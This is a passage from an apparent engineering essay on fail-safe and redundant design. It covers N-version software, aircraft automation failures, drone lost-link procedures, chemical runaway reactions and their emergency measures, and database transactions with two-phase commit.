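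Air Transat Flight 236 lost both engines over the Atlantic in August 2001 from a different kind of shared cause, running out of fuel. A fuel line on the right engine leaked, and the crew, seeing an imbalance between the tanks, opened a valve that fed fuel from the good side into the leak. Having a second engine gave no protection because the leak drained the fuel for both. The Airbus A330 glided for about 19 minutes to an airfield in the Azores, and all 306 people on board survived.

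### Programs that fail on the same inputs

If a program has a fault, three copies of it will produce the same wrong output at the same moment, and a voter will pass it on. In N-version programming, one proposed remedy, several teams write the program separately from one specification, and the system uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently.

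Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. After every version had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. They did so in 1,255, and in two cases eight versions failed at once. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found that some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, and some had made different errors that caused failures on the same unusual inputs.

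Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already published a model in 1985 that explains why separate teams are not enough. Let m be the average chance that a version fails on a random input, and v the variance of that chance from one input to another. Then:

P(both versions fail) = m² + v

Suppose 99% of inputs cause no failures, while each of the rest causes one version in ten to fail. A single version then fails on one input in a thousand. If two versions failed independently, both would fail on one input in a million. In this example, both fail on one in ten thousand (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1), because the inputs that are harder for one version are also harder for the other.

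Defenders of diverse software, chiefly Algirdas Avižienis and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that the programmers were students working without the discipline of an industrial project. They argued that better specifications and stricter separation between teams would remove many shared faults, and their own six-language experiment with automatic landing software found few. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some proponents of misdescribing their work, which had rejected the assumption of independence for one program but had not claimed that diversity was useless. In a later experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, versions again failed together.

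The 1986 counts are also a good argument for diversity. A single version failed, on average, in about 700 of the million cases. The counts imply that if three randomly chosen versions vote, a majority fails in about 37. That is 19 times better than one version, though independent failures would have made it more than 600 times better. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that deliberately different methods could in theory do even better than independence, if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other.

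Aircraft makers have drawn different conclusions. Airbus uses different types of computer running different software on the same aircraft. Boeing planned three separate programming teams for the 777 but dropped the plan because, as Yeh later explained, the teams asked so many questions about the requirements that the answers undermined their independence. It kept the different processors and compiled the same program for each. Cost was the other obstacle to writing several versions, and it has fallen. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun experimenting with many versions written by language models. Versions from one model, or from models trained on similar code, may well share more errors than the students' versions did.

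### Handing control to the pilot, and taking it back

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an A330, was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its speed. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, the speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected as designed, and the controls switched to alternate law, which has no stall protection. The aircraft was still flying normally at that point.

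The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled within about a minute. The captain returned from his rest break a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the speed readings were largely valid again, but nobody recognised the stall. The stall warning made it harder to recognise, because the computers rejected the sensor data that triggered the warning whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. The warning therefore stopped in the deepest part of the stall and started again when the pilot briefly lowered the nose. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

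In more than a dozen earlier cases known to the BEA, crews of similar aircraft lost speed data and kept control. So handing over to a pilot usually works, but the pilot has rarely flown by hand at that height and must first find out what has failed. A designer who counts the pilot as a backup channel should therefore assign the pilot a failure rate too. In 2013 the FAA required airlines to train pilots to recover from full stalls.

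Garmin's Autoland, certified in 2020 for some smaller aircraft, is an automatic fallback for the pilots. It can choose an airport, fly there while announcing the planned landing by radio, land and stop the engines. It normally starts when a passenger presses a button or when the pilot seems incapacitated. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) reported the first emergency use, by a Beechcraft King Air near Denver on 20 December 2025.

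FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that the aircraft lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet and the system started by itself. The two pilots were conscious, but they chose to watch the system instead of disengaging it because the flying conditions were difficult. Nobody was hurt. Thurber (2025), in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*, adds that the aircraft left for Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet, low enough to fly without a pressurised cabin. One landing is little evidence of reliability, especially with two pilots ready to intervene, but the system did take the aircraft all the way to a passive safe state.

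### When the automatic system gives the wrong command

Disconnecting automatic control is dangerous if nobody takes over well, but so is leaving it connected when its data are wrong. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, another A330, twice pitched nose-down without pilot command while cruising off Western Australia. In its final report of 2011, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau counted 119 injured among the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously.

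One of three units that supply air data had begun to send brief false spikes in angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, while the other two still gave the flight computers correct readings. When a reading jumped, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted fresh data, so a second spike that arrived just as this period ended could get through. The computers then reacted to a stall that did not exist. Airbus changed the algorithm. The bureau knew of no other such case in more than 28 million flight hours on these aircraft, so ordinary flight testing had almost no chance of finding the flaw.

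The Boeing 737 MAX had less protection against a bad reading. Its Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) turned the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high, and it used one sensor at a time. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Indonesia's 2019 final report found that the Lion Air sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS could move the stabiliser for more than nine seconds at a time, and it started again five seconds after the pilot had trimmed against it. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the pilots on the Lion Air flight and on the same aircraft's previous flight took about eight.

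Before the MAX returned to service in late 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stop working if they disagreed. This makes the function fail-passive, because a disagreement between two sensors does not identify which is right. The design is reasonable because a pilot can fly the MAX without MCAS but cannot move a fly-by-wire elevator without a working command. Whether a function should continue or stop after a fault depends on whether losing it is worse than having it act wrongly.

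In the 2025 A320 incident, a computer that moves the elevators was the suspected cause. Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026) reproduces the preliminary findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). A JetBlue flight from Cancun to Newark pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet with the autopilot still engaged. It lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people suffered minor injuries. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, by the French bureau BEA, says the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and probably happened while one elevator aileron computer was taking over from another. If so, the backup worked, but the changeover took long enough to throw people against the ceiling.

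On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls need. Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025) reported that about 6,000 jets were affected, more than half the fleet. Regulators ordered airlines to replace the newest version of the flight-control computer, L104, with the earlier L103+ before the next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a repair base. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 US aircraft might need the change, which would take three hours' work each.

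The cause is less certain than the recall suggests. EASA's *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (April 2026) still called the computer's malfunction a "possible contributing factor", though it warned that in the worst case the elevator could overload the aircraft's structure. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains that a high-energy particle can flip a bit in a processor and that voting between channels normally hides the error. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other channel did not check, but calls this a guess. The NTSB had published no cause by then. AeroMorning cites an Airbus document describing L104 as an improvement meant to reduce the risk of losing control in flight, so airlines that returned to the old version removed one hazard but accepted somewhat more of this risk.

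### When the radio link fails

An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to take over if the remote pilot loses the radio signal, a failure engineers call lost link. Unlike the faults above, lost link can occur when the aircraft itself is working normally. The aircraft can then keep flying by itself, but nobody can change its plan.

A small drone that loses its control signal commonly hovers for a few seconds in case the signal returns, climbs to a preset height to clear obstacles, flies back to its starting point and lands. If the battery is too low for the return, it lands where it is. Larger unmanned aircraft follow a route the crew loaded in advance. They may circle at a chosen point while the crew tries to restore the link, then fly to an airfield or, as a last resort, to a place where a crash would do little harm. In controlled airspace, they can transmit the code 7400, which marks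 a lost link on air traffic controllers' screens. Controllers need to know the planned route beforehand, because they cannot instruct the aircraft to leave it.

The crew has to update this plan during the flight, since a route home that is safe at take-off may later lead through a storm or other traffic. The aircraft also has to follow the plan. In August 2010, a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout helicopter lost its link to its operators in Maryland and, because of a software fault, did not turn for home. It flew 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control.

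A US border service Predator B drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006 after its pilot's console froze. According to the NTSB, the pilot moved control to a second console without first matching its lever positions to those of the frozen one, and one lever cut off the engine's fuel. To save battery power, the aircraft shut down equipment including its satellite link. It then began its lost-link procedure, which called for a climb it could not make without engine power.

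## Chemical reactors: runaway reactions and emergency cooling, since 1976

Operators can safely leave a chemical batch alone only at certain points in its recipe. Between those points, somebody has to keep heating, cooling or stirring it. On Saturday 10 July 1976, the last shift before the weekend at the ICMESA plant in Meda, near Milan, went home while a batch was between two such points. Hours later the batch overheated and contaminated the neighbouring town of Seveso with dioxin.

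### Seveso, 1976

ICMESA was making trichlorophenol, an ingredient of a disinfectant for medicated soap, by a process described in *How the Study of Accident Case Histories Can Prevent Runaway Reaction Accidents* (Gustin, 2001). Workers loaded two tonnes of tetrachlorobenzene and one tonne of caustic soda into the reactor with two solvents, xylene and ethylene glycol, and held the mixture at 170°C for four hours. They then distilled off the solvents and quenched the batch with a large excess of cold water. According to *Seveso* (Hailwood, 2016), the instructions allowed a shutdown either before any solvent had come off or after the quench.

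That morning only about 15% of the glycol had distilled off when the workers closed the steam valve and, a quarter of an hour later, stopped the stirrer. Gustin writes that they wanted to keep the batch warm until Monday so that it would not crystallise. At 12:37, with nobody cooling the batch, a bursting disc, a thin plate that gives way at a set pressure, ruptured and released about two kilograms of dioxin with the rest of the batch. The cloud contaminated some 1,800 hectares, and 736 people had to leave their homes. *Icmesa chemical company, Seveso, Italy. 10th July 1976*, by the British safety regulator HSE, attributes no human deaths to the dioxin but says that many people fell ill and thousands of animals died.

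The cause puzzled investigators because the known decomposition of the mixture started at about 220°C, and the batch had been well below that. (Hailwood gives both 158°C and 185°C for its temperature at shutdown.) In 1981 T. G. Theofanous proposed that heat from the reactor wall had triggered the runaway. The vessel was only about a third full, and superheated steam had heated the wall above the liquid to around 300°C. Without stirring, radiation from the wall could heat a thin surface layer of the liquid until it began to decompose.

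Gustin argues that the batch needed no extra heat. The surplus caustic soda had reacted with the glycol to form a salt whose decomposition is autocatalytic, so it speeds up over time even at a constant temperature. The decomposition could have been under way at 160 or 170°C when the shift left, though those temperatures are inferred, because the laboratory tests Gustin describes started at 190°C. A quench would have dealt with the danger in both Theofanous's account, which blames stopping the stirrer, and Gustin's, which blames leaving the batch hot for hours.

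The disc could not make up for this. HSE says that ICMESA had set it at 3.5 bar to protect the vessel from the compressed air used to move materials. According to HSE, a disc with a lower setting would have vented the batch at a lower, less hazardous temperature. The plant also had no vessel to catch the vented material.

### Why cooling can fall behind

ESCIS's *Thermal Process Safety* (1993), a booklet by the Swiss chemical industry's safety commission, explains a runaway as a contest between heat production and heat removal. Most reactions run two to three times faster for every 10°C rise in temperature, so their heat output grows exponentially. The heat that a cooling jacket removes grows only in proportion to the temperature difference across the wall:

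heat removed = k × A × (T − Tc)

Here k measures how easily heat passes through the wall, A is the cooled area, T is the batch temperature, and Tc is the coolant temperature.

On a graph of heat rate against temperature, the curve for heat production typically crosses the straight line for heat removal twice. At the lower crossing the batch is stable, because a small temperature rise increases removal more than production and the batch cools back down. At the upper crossing, a small rise increases production more than removal. Above that temperature, this cooling can no longer stop the batch from heating itself, and the temperature climbs until the reactants run out or the vessel opens.

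If the cooling weakens, the line becomes flatter and the two crossings move together. Once they meet and disappear, the batch heats up from any starting temperature. ESCIS notes that plants often run at the upper crossing for economic reasons, because the reaction is faster there, and rely on a controller that keeps adjusting the jacket. Such a batch is in an actively held safe state even in normal operation.

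Larger reactors are harder to cool because heat production grows with the volume of the batch, while heat removal grows only with the surface of the vessel. In the booklet's examples, a 2.5 cubic metre steel reactor filled with sulphuric acid can lose 9.8 watts per kilogram, and a 6.5 cubic metre enamelled reactor can lose 4.2. Halving the stirrer speed in the smaller reactor reduces its heat removal to 6.9 watts per kilogram.

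### How much time is left

Safety reports used to give plant managers the heat of a decomposition and its rate at some temperature, and the managers had to work out whether the process was dangerous. *Thermal Process Safety* (2020), a lecture by the Swiss process safety specialist Francis Stoessel, describes a simpler way to present the same data. Engineers assume that cooling fails at the worst moment and that no heat escapes. They then calculate how hot the intended reaction will make the batch, and how long it can stay at that temperature before an unwanted decomposition runs away. R. Gygax had published this cooling-failure scenario by 1988, and Stoessel based a classification on it.

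The first result is the maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction, or MTSR:

MTSR = Tp + Xac × ΔTad

Tp is the process temperature. Xac is the accumulation, the fraction of the reaction that remains when cooling fails. ΔTad is the adiabatic temperature rise, the amount the complete reaction would heat the batch if no heat escaped.

The second is the time to maximum rate under adiabatic conditions, TMRad, which is roughly the time until the thermal explosion:

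TMRad = cp × R × T² / (q0 × E)

Here cp is the heat capacity of the batch, R the gas constant (8.314 J/(mol K)), T the starting temperature in kelvin, q0 the heat output of the decomposition at that temperature, and E its activation energy, which determines how much the reaction speeds up as the temperature rises. The formula divides R × T²/E, the temperature rise that makes the decomposition about 2.7 times faster, by q0/cp, the initial rate of heating.

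For example, a batch at 80°C with an accumulation of 0.3 and an adiabatic rise of 150°C has an MTSR of 80 + 0.3 × 150 = 125°C, or 398 K. If cp is 2 kJ/(kg K) and q0 is 10 W/kg at 125°C, the batch at first warms by 0.3°C a minute. If E is 100 kJ/mol, a rise of 13.2°C makes the decomposition 2.7 times faster. At the initial rate, that rise would take 13.2 / 0.3 = 44 minutes.

The same figures show how much depends on the accumulation:

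| Accumulation when cooling fails | MTSR | Time to maximum rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80°C | 27 hours |
| 0.1 | 95°C | 7 hours |
| 0.3 | 125°C | 44 minutes |
| 1 | 230°C | 8 seconds |

The last figure extrapolates the formula a long way, but no emergency measure could work in anything like that time. In the first row, even a batch that has finished reacting would explode after a little over a day if it stayed hot and no heat escaped, so it could explode over a weekend. ESCIS reports a similar case, in which a plant left 2.6 tonnes of a molten product in an unstirred reactor from Friday evening. The staff knew from a laboratory test that about 1% of it would decompose per day at 90°C, and they accepted the loss. However, heat had been able to escape in that test, and the reactor burst on Sunday evening.

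The 44 minutes have to cover detection, decision and action. Suppose operators take five minutes to notice an alarm and check that it is real, ten to work out what is wrong, and ten more to start backup cooling. Nineteen minutes are left, but the batch has warmed to 136°C and now gives off 23 W/kg, so a backup system designed for the original 10 W/kg could not hold its temperature. If an automatic system detects the fault and has cooling running within six minutes, the batch is at 127°C and gives off about 12 W/kg. Starting cooling 19 minutes earlier roughly halves the cooling capacity the plant needs.

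TMRad is usually a cautious estimate: it gives too short a time because the formula ignores how a reaction slows as its ingredients are consumed. For an autocatalytic decomposition it can give too long a time, because the heat output can be low at first and much higher some hours later. If Gustin is right about Seveso, a calculation from the heat output at the moment of shutdown might have been falsely reassuring.

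Stoessel rates the probability of a runaway as low if TMRad is at least 24 hours and high if it is eight hours or less. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Assessment of runaway probability* calls this a pragmatic substitute, because no direct measure of the probability exists. The rating reflects the chance of recovering once cooling has failed. A separate reliability analysis in Stoessel's procedure covers how often the pump will fail.

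### The five criticality classes

The classification uses two more temperatures. TD24 is the temperature at which TMRad is 24 hours. MTT, the maximum temperature for technical reasons, is usually the boiling point in an open vessel or the temperature at which the pressure reaches its limit in a closed vessel. The order of the four temperatures determines the class.

| Class | Order, from lowest | If cooling fails |
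|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tp, MTSR, MTT, TD24 | The batch neither boils nor decomposes; boiling would be a further barrier |
| 2 | Tp, MTSR, TD24, MTT | The batch neither boils nor decomposes, but boiling would come too late to help |
| 3 | Tp, MTT, MTSR, TD24 | The batch reaches its boiling point or pressure limit, but the intended reaction cannot trigger decomposition |
| 4 | Tp, MTT, TD24, MTSR | Only boiling or venting keeps the batch from decomposing |
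| 5 | Tp, TD24, then MTSR and MTT in either order | The intended reaction triggers decomposition before boiling or venting can stop it |

Classes 1 and 2 need no special measures. Classes 3 and 4 need technical measures, such as a condenser large enough for the vapour. For a class 5 process, the company has to redesign it or install emergency measures. The batch in the worked example has a TD24 of about 81°C, so it belongs to class 5 unless it boils within a degree of its working temperature.

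Stoessel's class 3 example is a 2.5-tonne batch in acetone, with a process temperature of 40°C, an MTSR of 81°C and a TD24 of 130°C. If cooling failed, the batch would boil at 56°C and produce 200 kW of heat, which its 250 kW condenser can handle. But ESCIS warns that whatever stopped the reactor's cooling may also have stopped the condenser's. In such a common-cause failure, the solvent vapour would not condense.

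The classes also apply to equipment in which nothing is supposed to react. In *Criticality Classes for Physical Unit Operations*, Stoessel, Nanchen and Tran-Van (2025) replace the cooling failure with a heating failure, and MTSR with the highest temperature the heating system can reach. In one example, a dryer's contents are stable up to 110°C. Heating the dryer with steam at up to 160°C puts it in class 5, but switching to hot water moves it to class 2 and makes an emergency system unnecessary.

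### When stopping the feed is enough

The table of accumulations shows why chemical companies often prefer to add one ingredient gradually. If each portion reacts as soon as it arrives, the accumulation stays near zero and closing the feed valve stops heat production almost at once. A spring can close that valve when power fails, so this kind of reactor can have an ordinary fail-safe stop, provided the finished mixture is stable at the process temperature.

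Stopping the feed comes too late when much of the ingredient is already in the vessel. The 125°C in the worked example was calculated for a feed that stops the moment cooling fails. If the feed continues, the temperature can climb towards 230°C. A batch process like the one at Seveso has no feed to stop, because all the reactants go in at the start.

An ingredient can also accumulate without anyone noticing. In February 1993, operators at Hoechst's Griesheim plant in Frankfurt forgot to restart a stirrer before adding caustic soda in methanol over several hours. The liquids settled in layers and barely reacted. The mixture stayed cooler than usual, so the operators heated it. When someone switched the stirrer on, the layers mixed and reacted all at once, and a safety valve released about ten tonnes of the mixture over the factory and two suburbs. Gustin calls lack of stirring the most frequent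 cause of accidents in processes where an ingredient is fed in gradually. Stoessel therefore recommends that the feed stop automatically if the stirrer fails, and also if the temperature is too low, because unreacted material accumulates in a cold reactor.

### Emergency measures compared

When stopping the feed is not enough, another measure has to remove the heat, slow the reaction or release the contents. The table gives the typical speed of each measure, which varies with plant size.

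| Measure | How it works | Speed | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the feed | Cuts off fresh reactant | Valve closes in seconds; heat fades as the remainder reacts | Low accumulation |
| Backup cooling | Restores heat removal through the jacket or a coil | Minutes | Separate water and power, stirring, a start before the point of no return |
| Quenching | Cold liquid cools and dilutes the batch | Seconds to minutes | A stored, compatible liquid, spare room in the vessel, mixing |
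| Dumping | The batch drains into a larger vessel of cold liquid | Minutes | A bottom valve that opens, a batch that still flows, a vessel kept ready |
| Inhibitor injection | A small dose of a chemical halts the reaction, mainly in polymerisation | Seconds to inject, longer to spread | A known inhibitor, mixing that works without mains power |
| Controlled depressurisation | Lower pressure makes solvent boil, which absorbs heat | Minutes | A volatile solvent, an early start, somewhere safe for the vapour |
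| Emergency relief | A disc or valve opens at a set pressure | Seconds | An opening large enough for gas and liquid together, a catch tank |

Backup cooling, quenching and inhibitor injection all depend on stirring, and a power failure can stop the stirrer and the cooling pump together. Quenching also needs empty space in the reactor. Bringing five tonnes of the example batch from 136°C back to 80°C would take about 2.2 tonnes of water at 20°C, so the reactor has to be no more than about two-thirds full beforehand.

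Boiling removes a great deal of heat. ESCIS calculates that a five-tonne batch producing 20 W/kg can stay at its boiling point by evaporating 330 kilograms of methanol an hour. But the vapour can carry liquid or foam into the vent pipe, which drastically reduces the flow.

Emergency relief works without power or human action, but it must open early enough. In one of Stoessel's class 5 examples, a safety valve set at 4 bar would open when the batch was at 125°C and producing 450 W/kg. If set at 0.5 bar, the valve would open at 79°C and 240 W/kg, and it could be much smaller.

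Stoessel also shows that a manual response may deserve little credit for reducing risk. In a sample analysis, the cold water supply fails once a year. An automatic feed stop reduces the risk tenfold and a relief valve reduces it a hundredfold. Functional safety standards express factors of this kind as safety integrity levels. Emergency cooling that an operator starts after an alarm gets a factor of one, which means no risk reduction.

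Staff can also switch off emergency cooling while the process still needs it, as happened at Three Mile Island. In April 2012 a steam supply problem at Mitsui Chemicals' Iwakuni-Ohtake works in Japan led to an emergency shutdown. According to Hailwood, the automatic system fed nitrogen to an oxidation reactor and switched it to emergency cooling water, and agitation continued. After about 70 minutes the staff saw that the temperature had not fallen and released the interlock to return to normal cooling water. This also stopped the nitrogen and the agitation. An organic peroxide kept decomposing and heating up in the upper part of the liquid, which had no cooling coil, while the lower part cooled. The reactor burst about an hour and a half after the staff released the interlock, killing one person and injuring 21.

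Companies can run their plants hotter if they have a reliable emergency system. *Simulation of Decomposition Reactions considering the Residual Cooling Capacity of Industrial Reactors* (Zentel, Serrer and colleagues, 2025) describes how BASF limits the temperature that a batch may reach after a cooling failure. From that limit, the batch must take at least 24 hours to reach the reactor's design temperature, which gives the fire brigade time to cool the vessel from outside. For one product in an insulated 35 cubic metre reactor, the limit is 180°C if the calculation assumes that no heat escapes, 190°C if it includes natural heat loss, and 245°C with active emergency cooling.

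According to the paper, the higher limits add capacity at the same level of safety. That is easier to accept for natural heat loss, which cannot break down, than for active cooling. If reactions double in speed every 10°C, the decomposition runs about ninety times faster at 245°C than at 180°C. If the emergency cooling also failed at the higher temperature, the time to respond would shrink from a day to about a quarter of an hour.

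### T2 Laboratories, 2007

T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, did not know that its process was class 5. The company made a petrol additive in a 2,450-gallon (9,300-litre) reactor. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) reports that one of the owners had first run about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor. A vessel of the same shape with 9,300 times the volume has about one twenty-first of the surface area per litre, so the small reactor could easily have lost the heat before anyone noticed it. The first full-size batch, in 2004, unexpectedly needed cooling, and the fifth ran away. T2 adjusted the recipe, kept producing the additive, and increased the batch size by a third in 2005.

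On 19 December 2007, operators were making batch 175. All the reactants, including blocks of sodium metal, were in the sealed vessel from the start. Under the procedure, operators turned off the heating at about 149°C, let the reaction warm the batch further, and started cooling at 182°C. This time the temperature kept rising. At 13:23 the control room operator had a colleague telephone the two owners about a cooling problem. They came back to the site. One owner looked at the reactor, warned employees to get away and returned to the control room. At 13:33 the reactor exploded with the force of 1,400 pounds (640 kilograms) of TNT. The explosion killed that owner and three employees and injured 32 people, most at neighbouring businesses.

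Laboratory tests for the U.S. Chemical Safety Board showed that there was so little time because the sodium reacted with the solvent above 199°C, only 17°C hotter than the point at which cooling began. In the test cells, this second reaction raised the temperature by 1,300°C a minute.

The investigators judged insufficient cooling to be the only credible cause, though they could not say which part had failed. The cooling jacket took town water through one supply valve and let it boil off. Cooling could have failed because the supply valve stuck closed, the drain valve stuck open, the compressed air that moved both valves failed, or mineral scale blocked the pipe. T2 did no preventive maintenance on these parts and ran them until they broke. An earlier version of the procedures told operators to fully open the supply valve and a manual bypass if cooling failed, but the version in use did not.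 The site had backup water, but the operator could not switch to it quickly. No one could have quenched the batch with water either, because water reacts violently with sodium.

The last barrier was a bursting disc set at 400 psi (28 bar). The investigators concluded that once the second reaction had begun, a relief opening of any size at that setting would probably not have saved the vessel. Set at 75 psi (5 bar), the same four-inch disc would probably have opened during the first reaction and let the solvent boil off, carrying away heat and reactants. The process safety time was at least the ten minutes between the telephone call and the explosion, since the cooling may have failed before anyone reported it. An automatic backup supply might have restored cooling in that time, but people who first had to drive to the site could not.

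### Givaudan in Louisville, 2024

On 12 November 2024 a reactor exploded at a caramel-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky. The plant belonged to Givaudan, the Swiss company that had been ICMESA's majority owner at the time of the Seveso accident. The explosion killed two employees, seriously injured three and threw the 2,000-pound (900-kilogram) reactor shell 245 feet (75 metres) into a residential yard.

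According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026), making the colouring normally releases carbon dioxide and vapour, which a control valve in the vent line let out at a steady pressure. On the day of the explosion, the valve failed in the closed position. The rising temperature and pressure accelerated the decomposition of the sugar ingredient, which gave off more heat and gas. The cooling water could not control the reaction. The emergency relief system opened as designed at 75 psi (5 bar), the highest pressure the vessel was rated for, but the reaction produced gas faster than the system could release it. The last recorded peak was 237 psi (16 bar).

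The relief system would have had to be four times larger to prevent the rupture. Nobody had designed the relief system or the cooling for this reaction, because the managers did not know that the sugar could behave this way. Tests in 2012 had revealed the hazard in another of the plant's products, but that knowledge was lost before the reactor went into service in 2021. The investigators blamed poor hazard reviews, poor record-keeping, and US safety rules that do not cover many processes of this type.

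The plant had one measure that required no chemistry, which was to evacuate staff if the reactor exceeded its safe limits for temperature or pressure. The reactor exceeded both, but no alarm marked the limits, and training had not taught operators how dangerous it was to exceed them. They stayed to find the fault. The control room, 40 feet (12 metres) from the reactor, collapsed on the two who died.

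## Software transactions and deployments: undoing or finishing partial work, since the 1970s

Many computer tasks, like the batch at Seveso, are safe to stop at certain points but not between them. A bank's program that moves £100 from one customer to another has to change two balances. If the computer loses power after the first change, £100 has left one account without reaching the other, and other programs will act on the incorrect records. Since the 1970s, software engineers have dealt with this by either undoing the unfinished work or completing it.

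### Atomic transactions and the write-ahead log

A transaction is a group of changes that belong together. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) defines it by three properties. It is atomic (either all its changes take effect or none do), durable (its effects survive later failures) and consistent (it changes the data correctly). Jim Gray had helped to build System R, an experimental IBM database. *The Recovery Manager of the System R Database Manager* (Gray, McJones and colleagues, 1981) explains how System R kept transactions atomic and durable.

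The database keeps a log on disk. Before it replaces any stored balance, it writes the old and new values to the log, which is why engineers call this a write-ahead log. If Ann has £500 and Ben has £200, the log of a £100 transfer reads:

1. Start of transfer
2. Ann's balance: old 500, new 400
3. Ben's balance: old 200, new 300
4. Commit

The transaction commits at the instant the fourth record reaches the disk. After a crash, the database looks for that record and acts accordingly:

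| Last record on disk | Balances the crash may have left | What recovery does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ann 500 or 400, Ben 200 | Undoes: Ann 500, Ben 200 |
| 3 | Ann 500 or 400, Ben 200 or 300 | Undoes: Ann 500, Ben 200 |
| 4 | Ann 500 or 400, Ben 200 or 300 | Completes: Ann 400, Ben 300 |

Recovery does not need to find out how far the program had got in updating the balances, because the log contains enough information to either undo the changes or finish them. A second crash can interrupt recovery, so System R left the log and the last saved copy of the data unchanged until recovery had finished. Another attempt would then start from the same point.

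The database routinely undid transactions. About 97% of transactions succeeded, and most of the rest failed because a user had made a mistake or cancelled. At one transaction a second, the database undid about two a minute. It could also undo only part of a transaction. For example, a ticket agent booking a journey of several flights could return to a save point after the last correct booking and continue from there.

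The whole system crashed every few days and recovered within seconds or minutes. System R deliberately crashed itself when it detected damage to its own data structures. A sudden halt is fail-safe for a database with a log, because the disk keeps its contents without power and the log is enough to restore consistent accounts. Current databases follow the same rule, as Postgres Pro's *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)* explains for its edition of PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database.

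### Two-phase commit

A commit record settles the outcome only for data that share its log. Suppose Ann's account is in a database in London and Ben's is in another in Leeds. London could commit its half of the transfer just before Leeds crashes and undoes the other half. Two-phase commit prevents this by making one computer the coordinator:

1. The coordinator sends a *prepare* message to London and Leeds.
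2. Each database checks that it can make its change. If it can, it locks the account against other transactions, writes the change to its log and replies *prepared*. Up to this point, either database can still abort (cancel) its half on its own.
3. If both reply *prepared*, the coordinator writes a commit record to its own log and sends *commit* to both. If either refuses or takes too long, the coordinator sends *abort*.
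4. Each database carries out the decision and releases its lock.

This takes six messages. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) describes a five-message version in which the first database prepares without waiting for a request. They assume that a failed computer stops and still has its records after repair. The protocol does not protect against a computer that keeps running and does the wrong thing.

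### Why a prepared database has to wait

Suppose Leeds has replied *prepared* and then loses contact with both London and the coordinator. Perhaps London also prepared, and the coordinator told it to commit. London has then already taken £100 from Ann, and if Leeds aborts, the money disappears. Or perhaps London refused and the coordinator aborted the transfer. If Leeds then commits, Ben receives £100 that nobody paid. Leeds has received the same messages in both cases, so no rule for committing or aborting could be right in both, and Leeds can only wait.

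If Leeds can reach London, it may find out the outcome. But if London has also prepared and has not received a decision, both must wait for the coordinator, which may have recorded a commit just before it failed. *Distributed Recovery*, a chapter of a 1987 textbook by Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman, calls working computers in this position "blocked".

Waiting protects the money, even through a power failure, because the prepared change is on disk. But the lock also stays in place, so Ben cannot withdraw from his account. This state is safe against one hazard, mismatched accounts, but creates another problem, as the third note in IEC's 2016 definition warns. PostgreSQL's manual page *PREPARE TRANSACTION* also warns that leaving a transaction prepared for a long time interferes with reclaiming storage and, in extreme cases, could make the database shut down.

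*Managing Distributed Transactions*, part of Oracle's database manual, advises administrators to let the software finish such transactions automatically once the failure is over. In a long outage, they can force a commit or an abort by hand to release the locks. If they guess wrong, one database has committed and the other has not, and people have to find and correct the difference.

Oracle also lets programmers make a wrong guess less harmful. When a transaction moves an employee's record between two databases, the programmer can attach advice for the administrators to commit the insertion and cancel the deletion. If they follow it without consulting each other, the worst result is two copies of the record, which is better than losing it.

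Engineers have mostly tried to make waiting rare by making the coordinator less likely to become unavailable. Gray and Lamport replace it with a group of 2F + 1 coordinators that can reach a decision as long as F + 1 are working. Three coordinators can thus tolerate the loss of one, and five the loss of two, but this requires more messages. The group needs a majority because otherwise two parts of it that lost contact might decide differently.

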